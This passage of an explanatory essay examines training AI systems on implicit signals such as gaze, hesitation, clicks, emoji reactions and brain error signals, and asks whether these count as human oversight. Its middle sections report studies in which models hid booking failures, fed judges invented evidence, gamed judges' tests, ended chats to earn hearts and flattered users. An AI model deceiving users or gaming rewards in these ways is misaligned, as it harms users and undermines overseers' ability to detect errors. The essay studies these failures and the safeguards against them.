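Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse-only version's lead over the text-only one is unlikely to be chance. The answers also became about 11% shorter, which rules out the usual worry that training just taught the models to write more. Adding gaze seems to have made the results worse, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the training picked up noise from the webcams.

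Some of the advantage of mouse movements over the workers' own labels may come from a difference in training, so the result doesn't show that mouse movements are better than asking people. Every reward model gave a confidence with each prediction, and the researchers used a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. They used ordinary DPO for the workers' labels, which came without a confidence.

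There is also little evidence that people would notice the improvement. For one of the eight models, crowd workers rated answers to 30 prompts and found them more relevant and factual after DPO, though slightly less informative. But they rated the version that used both mouse and gaze data, so only an AI judge has assessed the version with the largest gain.

### What a pause can show

Interpreting mouse paths and gaze as preferences requires labelled examples, but psychologists already have a theory of hesitation. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equal. The drift-diffusion model explains this by treating a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the preferred option at an average speed *v*, with random jitter. If it reaches +*a*, the person picks the first option, recorded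 as +1. If it reaches −*a*, they pick the second, recorded as −1.

The drift *v* is the strength of the preference. The distance *a* is the person's caution, because someone with a higher *a* waits for more evidence. The model leads to three formulas:

mean choice = tanh(*av*)

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*)

mean choice ÷ mean decision time = *v*/*a*

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and it cancels out in the ratio. Suppose two people have the same preference, *v* = 0.5, but one is twice as cautious.

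| | Less cautious (*a* = 1) | More cautious (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred option | 73% of the time | 88% of the time |
| Mean decision time | 0.92 | 3.05 |
| Estimate from choices and times (*v*/*a*) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Estimate from choices alone (2*av*) | 1 | 2 |

The ratio makes the cautious person's preference look half as strong. Choices alone make it look twice as strong, because the drift-diffusion model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2*av*. Multiplying the two estimates gives 2*v*², which doesn't depend on caution. Half of that is 0.25 for both people, and the square root is 0.5, the correct answer. But a developer can only do this if each person answers the same question many times, and people who rate chatbot answers usually see each pair once.

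Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. With *a* = 1, someone with *v* = 2 picks their preferred option 98% of the time, and someone with *v* = 3 picks it 99.8% of the time. Telling these two people apart by their choices alone would take a great many choices, but the second person decides in about two-thirds of the time the first person takes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. A quick skip suggests the customer really isn't interested, while a slow one suggests they were tempted.

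Li and colleagues used the ratio *v*/*a* to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of time. A person's caution shrinks all their ratios by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the options. The researchers fitted the model to participants in three real datasets and then simulated the learning. Using response times reduced errors in all three, which shows that response times are valuable if people decide roughly as the model describes.

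Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the method to neural-network reward models. If *a* is 1, the difference in reward between two options, *r*, equals the mean choice divided by the mean decision time, *t*. The obvious approach is to minimise (*Y* − *rt*)², where *Y* is the recorded choice. But *t* is itself an estimate, and any error in it distorts *r*. They therefore minimise

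(*Y* − (*T* − *t*)*r*₀ − *rt*)²

where *T* is the time the person actually took and *r*₀ is a rough first estimate of *r*. If *t* is too high by δ, the average value inside the brackets changes by δ(*r*₀ − *r*), compared with −δ*r* in the simpler version. The error in the time now matters only as far as the first estimate was also wrong. If both are out by 0.1, the change is only 0.01.

Hesitation is harder to measure with text, because people have to read the options before they can weigh them. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time needed to take in the options may be roughly constant for images but can depend on the text. Their method tolerates small errors in the estimate of this time. But a long chatbot answer could take a minute to read, and the few seconds of hesitation at the end would be hard to detect.

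People also differ in what they want. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that response times can recover a group's average preference even if each anonymous member makes only one choice. Suppose that 80% of a group mildly prefer answer A (*v* = 0.5), 20% strongly prefer answer B (*v* = −3), and everyone has *a* = 1. Answer A wins about 58% of the choices, but the average preference is −0.2, in favour of B. This average can't be recovered from the choices alone, but it can be with response times, because the minority's stronger preference makes them answer faster.

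*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that new users' choices alone aren't always enough for a reward model to infer what they value, and that adding response times solves this problem.

The main result from Echenique and colleagues assumes that everyone is equally cautious. If the people who strongly preferred B were also more cautious, their slow answers would look like mild preferences and the estimate would shift towards A. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing response times only within one person's answers. It assumes only that a person's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, without specifying a formula for the relationship. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% as much data as a standard reward model to perform equally well.

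Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times were not a useful guide to the strength of a preference in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chatbot answers. The workers also filled in categories and justifications for each comparison, and the time this took probably hid any hesitation over the choice itself. Agreement between the four people who judged each pair worked much better, and raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. This agreement is explicit feedback, because it comes from asking more people.

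Suppose the benefits office's vendor uses the ratio from this model of hesitation to measure how strongly caseworkers agree with the AI system's recommendations. A caseworker who approves a refusal after four seconds, without opening the payslips, will appear to agree more strongly than one who checks them for three minutes and then approves. Carelessness also raises the ratio. With *v* = 0.5, halving a person's caution from 1 to 0.5 doubles the ratio from 0.5 to 1. Training on these estimates would therefore give the most weight to the least careful approvals.

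### Clicks and position bias

Search engines have the longest experience of learning from behaviour, and their main difficulty is that people can't click on what they haven't seen. Users look at the top of a list of results much more than the bottom, so the top results collect clicks whether or not they are the best. Researchers call this position bias, and a common model of it is a simple product:

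P(click) = P(the user examines that position) × P(the result appeals to them)

Suppose users examine the first result 90% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time. The first appeals to 20% of the people who examine it and the fifth to 50%. The first result gets clicks from 18% of users and the fifth from 15%, so the worse result looks better. Dividing each result's click rate by its examination rate recovers the 20% and 50%. To estimate the examination rates, a search engine can randomly swap the positions of results for a small share of users and measure how much the clicks change.

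In 2002, Thorsten Joachims used a simpler approach that compares a clicked search result only with the results above it. Someone who clicks the third result has probably seen the first two, so software can record that they preferred the third to both. It records no preference between the third and the tenth, because they may not have seen the tenth.

Chatbots produce few clicks to learn from. According to Chang and colleagues, users rarely open the links in an answer, and it isn't clear what it means when they do. Copying is a possible substitute. Chang and colleagues cite *ImplicitRM* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, as an example of using click and copy data to improve language models. Copying has a bias similar to position bias. People copy code or a draft email because they need it somewhere else, but they may only need to read an explanation. If a developer treats every uncopied answer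 as a failure, the model will be trained to write text that people paste elsewhere.

Even explicit ratings can depend on the order in which people see the answers. In a study by Chang and colleagues, workers who compared a chatbot's latest answer with its previous one preferred the latest 70% of the time. The researchers treated this as a bias and discarded some of those comparisons to even out the numbers.

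The caseworker's clicks are biased in the opposite direction from a search user's. A search result that nobody examines gets no clicks, but a caseworker can approve a recommendation without examining it, because they have to click something to close the case. Suppose caseworkers examine 30% of recommendations, agree with 60% of those, and approve all the rest unexamined. The approval rate is 70% + (30% × 60%) = 88%. An office where caseworkers examine every recommendation and agree with 88% of them would have the same approval rate.

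## What happens when an AI system is trained on the reactions it draws?

A company that trains an AI system on people's reactions wants the system to do better work. But the system can also get better reactions by changing how people respond to the same work, for example by making its mistakes harder to see. The reward is the same either way, so training can reinforce both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: whether an output is correct, whether a person judges it correct, and how a reward model predicts that person would judge it. Training raises the reward model's predicted rating, but correctness reliably rises with it only if people can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

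### Fewer errors, or fewer noticed errors

ErrPs depend on a person noticing the error, so penalizing a system for ErrPs rewards it for hiding errors as much as for avoiding them.

In the benefits office, the decoder's count of ErrPs fell from 212 to 206 when the caseworker noticed only half of the 20 bad recommendations. The count would also be 206 if the AI system improved and made only 10 bad recommendations, and the caseworker noticed them all. A vendor that trains the system to lower this number rewards both changes equally.

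This can happen without the system intending it. Suppose some of its summaries mention a conflicting payslip in the first line and others leave it out. Wrong refusals draw fewer ErrPs when the summary leaves the payslip out, so training makes such summaries more common.

This is an inference from how the reward works, and no experiment with brain signals appears to have tested it. Most of the ErrP experiments couldn't have tested it, because the agent had no live person to influence. In the 2017 robot experiment people reacted live, but the arm moved in full view and its mistakes were unlikely to go unseen, so penalising ErrPs was a reasonable way to train it.

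The nearest evidence comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried.

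Another language model simulated the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can teach a model to hide errors, but not how often this happens in real products.

Wen and colleagues tested the effect on real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They were paid more for correct verdicts. The judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF than before, while correctness barely changed.

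The judges also became less accurate. In one version of the question-answering task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The answers had begun to include selective or invented evidence.

The programming task matches the hidden-error argument especially closely. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in a set that averaged 34. The model learned to write programs that passed the judges' own tests but were still wrong, and its code became harder to read.

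### Hearts and thumbs at scale

Meta has tried this kind of training on a live chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart emoji. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train three chatbots, giving the heart prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

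| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight learned to end conversations that weren't over, and repeatedly said goodbye to users who typed gibberish. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system finds a way to score well that its developers didn't want.

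The hearts carried useful information. New users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later, and the reward model's scores closely tracked the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But users gave only about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages, so a 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000 messages, while every user got a chatbot that scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

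OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

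OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good, including a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version of GPT-4o. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of users' positive signals, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

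OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the problem. The trial is more troubling for anyone who wants to use reactions as a check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied heavily on users' approval to judge whether the training had worked.

Thumbs and hearts are a lenient test for implicit signals because users give them deliberately. Han and colleagues call hearts implicit, but a user has to hold a finger on the message and choose the emoji, and can decide not to. People whose gaze or brain activity is used for training make no such decision, and have less chance to keep a misleading reaction out of the data.

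Involuntary signals may have one advantage, since a user can give a thumbs-up out of politeness but probably can't produce or suppress an error-related potential (ErrP) for that reason. These signals don't help with errors the user never notices.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 rated interactions on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs from the chatbot got more thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had acted on its advice against their own values got fewer. In the second group, users often expressed regret. A simple explanation is that people mark down the harms they recognise, though the comparison is only observational.

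### How much of the flattery comes from ratings?

People seem to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants trusted a sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again. The chatbot also made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

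But training on preferences is probably not the main source of sycophancy in language models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

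This is good evidence that ratings aren't to blame for all flattery. It is weaker evidence about live reactions, because the preference training used fixed sets of paired answers. A model trained on a fixed set can pick up its biases, but can't try new ways to please people and learn from the results. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could, because each round of training used reactions to the latest version. Chang and colleagues hope for, but haven't yet run, a similar loop with mouse and gaze data, in which better answers would attract more users and so provide more behaviour to learn from.

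The way researchers ask for a judgment also matters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, and looked separately at cases where agreeing was wrong because the user had made an invalid moral claim. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries compare four answers at a time, the margin was −2.3 points. The two datasets differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a more deliberate setting can remove much of the reward for flattery.

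### What people linger on and what they want

Social media feeds have relied on less deliberate signals for longer. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets partly by predicting whether a user would linger on one for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this ranking with a chronological feed for 806 users and asked them about each tweet (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

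The ranked feed contained more anger than the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users wanted to see its tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but its political tweets less (by 0.18). So engagement was a fair guide to what people wanted in general, but it was misleading about the tweets most likely to provoke a reaction.

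Some users recognise that they engage with low-quality news posts despite wanting better ones. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 such young adults for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They excluded people without this gap between preference and behaviour, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

Asking people what they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed showed less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

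Platforms may be able to pursue other goals while keeping users engaged. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a large field experiment, reports that its five alternative ranking systems reduced polarisation without losing engagement.

### Can developers prevent it?

One response is to combine reactions with other rewards and cap the weight given to reactions. When Han and colleagues did this with a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes and a much smaller loss of helpfulness, although "bye" still became almost three times as common. A moderate weight also worked best for the simulated arm that Kim and colleagues trained on brain signals, but that arm had no live person to influence. OpenAI was already combining many rewards when its update failed.

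A cap makes hiding errors less worthwhile, but it doesn't make avoiding them any more attractive by comparison. With the benefits office's decoder and a weight of λ on the brain signal, a noticed error costs an average of 0.8λ and an unnoticed one 0.2λ. Suppose another part of the reward also takes off *c* points for every error, noticed or not. Then

gain from hiding an error = 0.6λ

gain from avoiding an error = 0.6λ + *c*

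Avoiding an error earns *c* more points than hiding it, whatever the value of λ. If λ is 1 and *c* is 0.1, hiding an error earns 0.6 points and avoiding it earns 0.7. If avoiding errors also loses the system more than 0.1 points in some other way, such as through slower work, hiding them earns more. Lowering λ to 0.1 cuts the gain from hiding to 0.06 points, which may be too little to make hiding worthwhile. But only a check that finds errors the caseworker misses can raise *c*.

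Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, but the harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about its failures, but it instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

The most promising safeguard is to reserve some deliberate judgments for checking the system and never train on them. Wen and colleagues could tell that approval had risen but correctness had not only because they had answers from people who had worked without a time limit, and full sets of tests for the programs. OpenAI's expert testers provided a similar check, and their doubts turned out to be right, but the company gave more weight to users' reactions. Both cases show that independent judgments can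 reveal the problem, but neither tested whether routine checks of this kind would prevent it.

The held-out cases also have to include cases where the system misbehaves. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, only 2% of simulated users would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. A check on randomly chosen users would find the behaviour in at most about 2% of conversations, which is easy to miss in an average.

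### The effect on oversight

A reaction is a useful check on an AI system only if it depends on what the system did wrong, and training on the reaction can weaken that link. If the benefits office's vendor trains the system on the caseworker's ErrPs, an alarm based on those ErrPs becomes harder to interpret as training continues.

Adding a second signal from the same person may not help much, because gaze, hesitation and ErrPs could all miss the same error if the summary gives the caseworker no reason for doubt.

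Deliberate decisions are at risk too. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study were trying to find errors and had money at stake, but they still did worse once a model had learned from judgments like theirs. If a vendor trains its system to avoid overrides, the system may learn to write recommendations that caseworkers are less likely to question, whether or not the recommendations are right. The office would then need some reviews that don't depend on how the system presents a case. For example, a second caseworker could decide a random sample of claims from the payslips, without seeing the AI's summary, and the office could keep those decisions out of the training data.

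## What separates an overseer from a source of data?

A caseworker is checking the AI system's work when they decide claims from the payslips, but may only be supplying it with data when their glances and error-related brain signals (ErrPs) are used to train it. The same person at the same desk can do either, so the difference has to lie in what they know, intend and can change.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

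In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as mainly a way to reduce risk. They argue that a person can reduce risk effectively only if they meet four conditions.

The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button can provide it. If a tool ranks university applicants, the staff's ability to disregard the ranking may be enough. Someone who can only watch has no causal power, and neither does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

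Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. An overseer needs to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve, though they don't need perfect knowledge.

A person has self-control if they can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

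Finally, a person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of people of colour. That person could have power, knowledge and self-control, and would use all three to do harm.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues also admit that their conditions are better for judging whether oversight is effective than whether something counts as oversight at all. But if a person meets none of the conditions through a particular signal, it is hard to see how they could oversee anything with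 it.

### Testing the caseworker's signals

Suppose the benefits office records the caseworker's pauses and gaze for later training and freezes a case whenever the decoder detects an ErrP, but hasn't told the caseworker about either practice. The conditions for oversight apply to people, so the test for each signal is whether the caseworker could use it to prevent a wrong refusal.

| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
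|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Affects only later versions of the system | Doesn't know that looking has any effect | Can look elsewhere, but not as a way to change the result | Looks in order to read |
| Pause | Affects only later versions of the system | Doesn't know that pausing has any effect | Can hurry or wait, but not as a way to change the result | May not be thinking about the claim |
| ErrP | Freezes the case, if the decoder detects it | May have noticed an error, but doesn't know about the freeze | Can't choose to produce or suppress it | None, because it is involuntary |
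| Click | Settles the case | Only after reading the evidence | Can approve or reject | Depends on whether the aim is a correct decision or a closed case |

The ErrP has the most immediate effect of the three implicit signals, but the caseworker doesn't choose to produce it. Similarly, an airline passenger whose fever sets off a thermal camera holds up the queue without deciding to.

Only the click can meet all four conditions. If the caseworker clicks after four seconds without opening the payslips, the click meets at most three, because the caseworker lacks epistemic access. The caseworker could have rejected the recommendation, but didn't know that a payslip contradicted it. On a strict reading of the conditions, this ignorance would also excuse the caseworker from moral responsibility, which seems too lenient when the payslips were attached to the case.

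### Responding to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) address this problem by proposing two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing. They developed their account for autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. They base the conditions on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

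The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. That person's responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a caseworker who chose not to open the payslips is responsible for what they failed to learn. If the office allows four seconds per case, whoever set that pace is responsible.

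Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons people have for and against what it does. The test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what would have happened if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies. The software gave the right answers, but by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

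The same test works for the software that freezes cases. If a payslip contradicted a refusal, the software would freeze the case only if the caseworker had read the payslip and noticed the contradiction. If the refusal were correct but the summary contained a startling typing error, the software might still freeze the case. To that extent, it responds to surprise rather than to wrong refusals, much as the photo software responded to snow.

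This failure is a matter of degree, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system respond reliably enough for its purpose. In the 2017 experiment with hand gestures, people could see at once whether the robot arm had obeyed them, and the decoder detected most of the arm's mistakes. That robot did respond to its users' reasons, at least for simple and visible errors.

Reactions are a poorer guide when a problem shows only across several decisions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, whom the head has a duty to supervise. No single refusal would be surprising, so there would probably be no ErrP to decode. To find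 the problem, someone has to look at the week's refusals together and compare them with the head's duties.

Baum and colleagues also take up the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that a system should track the good reasons for or against an action, which may differ from what moves the person in charge. A caseworker might hesitate over a claim because the claimant has a foreign name. A system trained on hesitation would learn from this unease, although a foreign name is no reason to refuse a benefit. Deliberate decisions can be prejudiced too, but a manager can ask for the reasons behind a decision and reject bad ones.

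Some reactions are in themselves good reasons for a system to change what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a care robot should respond more to its user's signs of distress than a robot in a shop should. If a patient winces while a robot is lifting them, the robot should stop, even if the patient has no opinion of its technique. The wince shows that the patient needs protection, but it doesn't put the patient in charge of the robot. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, similarly say that patients using a mental health chatbot are not its oversight personnel.

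### What a reaction means and what a person means

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes two senses of "mean". In "those spots mean measles", the spots are a natural sign. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. It also makes no sense to ask what anyone meant by them.

Grice contrasts the spots with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. The rings still mean this if the conductor makes them by mistake when half the seats are empty. Unlike the spots, the rings come from someone who meant something by them. In Grice's analysis, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

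An ErrP is like the spots. If a phone call startles the caseworker and the decoder reports an error, the decoder, or the developer who relied on it, has misread the caseworker's reaction. The caseworker hasn't made a false statement about the claim. A note saying "this refusal is wrong, see the March payslip" is like the rings. It may be mistaken, but a colleague can check it against the payslip and argue with the person who wrote it. A claimant who appeals needs a decision that can be checked and disputed in this way.

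A single click can be used as both an instruction and a symptom. By clicking "approve", the caseworker instructs the office to refuse the claim, as the AI system recommended. A vendor that counts the same click as praise for the system is treating it as a symptom of the caseworker's opinion. That inference could be wrong, because the caseworker may have approved the refusal while thinking the system's reasoning was poor.

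Grice's distinction doesn't define oversight, because people can oversee a machine without telling anyone anything. Someone who unplugs a runaway robot doesn't need an audience for this to count as oversight, but they must have unplugged it on purpose.

### When a brain signal is an action

Young's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Action* takes up Wittgenstein's question of how someone raising an arm differs from the arm merely going up. The standard answer in philosophy is roughly that the movement is an action if the person's intention caused it in the right way. The condition "in the right way" rules out accidents. If someone intends to fire a gun and the thought makes them so nervous that their finger cramps on the trigger, the intention causes the shot, but they don't fire it intentionally.

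On this theory, what a passive brain-computer interface does in response to its user's brain activity is not the user's action. In Zander Labs' example, a search drone turns because its operator's brain produced an error signal. The operator did not intend to turn it, so no intention caused the turn, even if they are glad it happened.

An active brain-computer interface is different, because the user deliberately performs a mental task, such as imagining a movement, and software converts the resulting brain activity into a command. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed and was the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, plays computer chess this way. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* (Mehta, 2025) quotes him as saying of the cursor that "it would move where I wanted it to". A participant in the interview study *What is it like to use a BCI?* said, "I can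 make a machine do it."

Suppose a paralysed engineer supervises a robot arm in a factory. An eye tracker follows the engineer's gaze, and looking at a red square for one second stops the arm. The engineer sees the arm swing towards a colleague and looks at the square. The engineer has the power to stop the arm, knows why it should stop, can choose whether to stop it and wants to prevent an injury. This is full oversight, just as it would be if the engineer had pressed a button.

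The caseworker at the benefits office could use the same model of eye tracker as the engineer, and moves the same muscles. But the engineer knows what the look will do, looks in order to do it, and could have looked somewhere else, while the caseworker is only reading. The same distinction applies with an EEG headset or an implant, as long as the engineer can produce the signal deliberately.

A rule that gaze or brain signals can never count as oversight would therefore exclude some disabled people from overseeing AI for no good reason. The law seems to support this conclusion. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* considers it plausible to treat control by brain signals like control by muscles, since people who cause harm through a brain–computer interface are legally responsible for it. The public appears to agree.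 A German survey described in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* found strong support for holding users responsible for what they do through an interface, although users tend to deny responsibility when an action fails or does harm.

People can use an involuntary brain response to make a deliberate choice. Some spelling systems for paralysed people flash letters one after another and detect the brain's response to the letter the user is attending to. The user can't control the response, but can decide which letter to attend to, or ignore them all.

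This power to withhold a signal is hard to guarantee. Mehta imagines Arbaugh weighing two moves, pawn to d3 and pawn to d4. Considering a move and intending to make it both involve imagining it, and they activate overlapping areas of the brain. No known marker separates them, so the implant might play a move that Arbaugh was only considering. Mehta calls such a move voluntary but unintentional. This is a thought experiment, not a record of errors in Arbaugh's games. It matters for oversight because an overseer has to be able to consider stopping a machine without stopping it. A confirmation step would solve most of the problem but would add a delay.

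Reflexes are harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button without thinking. They count this as a real decision, while accepting that others might call it an instinctive reaction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, describe a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on as an example of someone who is in the loop but not in control. Both people act equally fast, but the overseer can see the worker and knows what the button will prevent, while the other person knows only that a light came on.

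An ErrP is as fast as a reflex, and it too depends on what the person has seen. But suppose stopping the robot would make it drop a heavy load on someone else. An experienced overseer can learn not to press the stop button in that situation, though they probably can't stop their brain from reacting to the robot's mistake.

### The best case for implicit signals

Implicit signals could still help an overseer by revealing doubts that people keep to themselves. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let an output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining why they disagreed. A caseworker in that position might look back at the income figure twice, hesitate and approve the refusal anyway. The log would record this hesitation, which the decision doesn't show. If the software then reopened the case, the caseworker could reconsider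 it without first having to contradict the system.

This is plausible, but no experiment appears to have tested whether gaze or brain signals reveal doubts that deference has suppressed. In the image-choice experiment described earlier, how often people looked back and forth was weakly related to their confidence, but they had no AI recommendation to defer to. Deference could also prevent the doubt from arising, leaving nothing to detect. If the report is the real obstacle, the office could require an explanation for approvals too, which needs no sensors.

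Speed is another advantage of ErrPs, which appear sooner than most people could say what was wrong. Near a moving robot, that could prevent an injury. A brake that responds to ErrPs is best thought of as a safety device, like the light curtains around dangerous machines in many factories, which stop the machine when someone's arm breaks a beam. Someone who triggers a light curtain this way isn't overseeing the machine. Engineers judge a light curtain by how often it fails to stop the machine and how often it stops it needlessly, and they should judge an ErrP brake the same way.

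The brake reduces the risk it was built to handle, and for that risk it hardly matters whether anyone calls it oversight. But people want an overseer partly to deal with problems that nobody planned for, and partly to explain and answer for what happened, and a brake can't do either.

Implicit signals look most promising for choosing which cases a person should re-examine. Baum and colleagues recommend that people set "escalation triggers" before an AI agent starts work. These are conditions, such as high stakes or great uncertainty, under which the agent must hand control back to a human. A reaction decoded from these signals could be another trigger.

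At the benefits office, the decoder flagged 206 of the 1,000 cases when the caseworker noticed only half of the 20 bad recommendations. The office could instead have picked 206 cases at random.

| Bad recommendations selected for review | Flagged by the decoder | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Those the caseworker had noticed (10) | 8 | about 2 |
| Those the caseworker had missed (10) | 2 | about 2 |
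| Total | 10 | about 4 |

The flagged cases contain more than twice as many bad recommendations, so the signal is useful even though most of its alarms are false. All of the gain comes from errors the caseworker had already noticed. The decoder does no better than chance on the errors they missed, so reviewing flagged cases can't replace reviewing random ones. The caseworker also has to open the payslips after each alarm, which may be a lot to ask when 196 of the 206 flagged cases turn out to be fine.

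A person can make their involuntary reactions part of how they oversee a machine. Suppose a robot operator knows how often the decoder errs, chooses to connect their ErrPs to the robot's brake, and can disconnect them at any time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Likewise, the operator is responsible for relying on the brake. They exercise oversight when they decide to use it and when they check how well it works, but not each time their brain produces an ErrP.

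The caseworker whose office never mentioned the decoder has made no such decision. Their situation is closer to the one that *Computing Human Overs[a]ight* (Tica and Santuber, 2025) describes, in which the AI system monitors the person who is supposed to be monitoring it.

### The people around the overseer

The four conditions describe one person and one system, but caseworkers rarely learn everything they need from a screen. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on the overseer's relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect. Banks draws on research in fields such as radiology, policing and law, which found that professionals' expertise comes from their dealings with other people and isn't something they simply possess.

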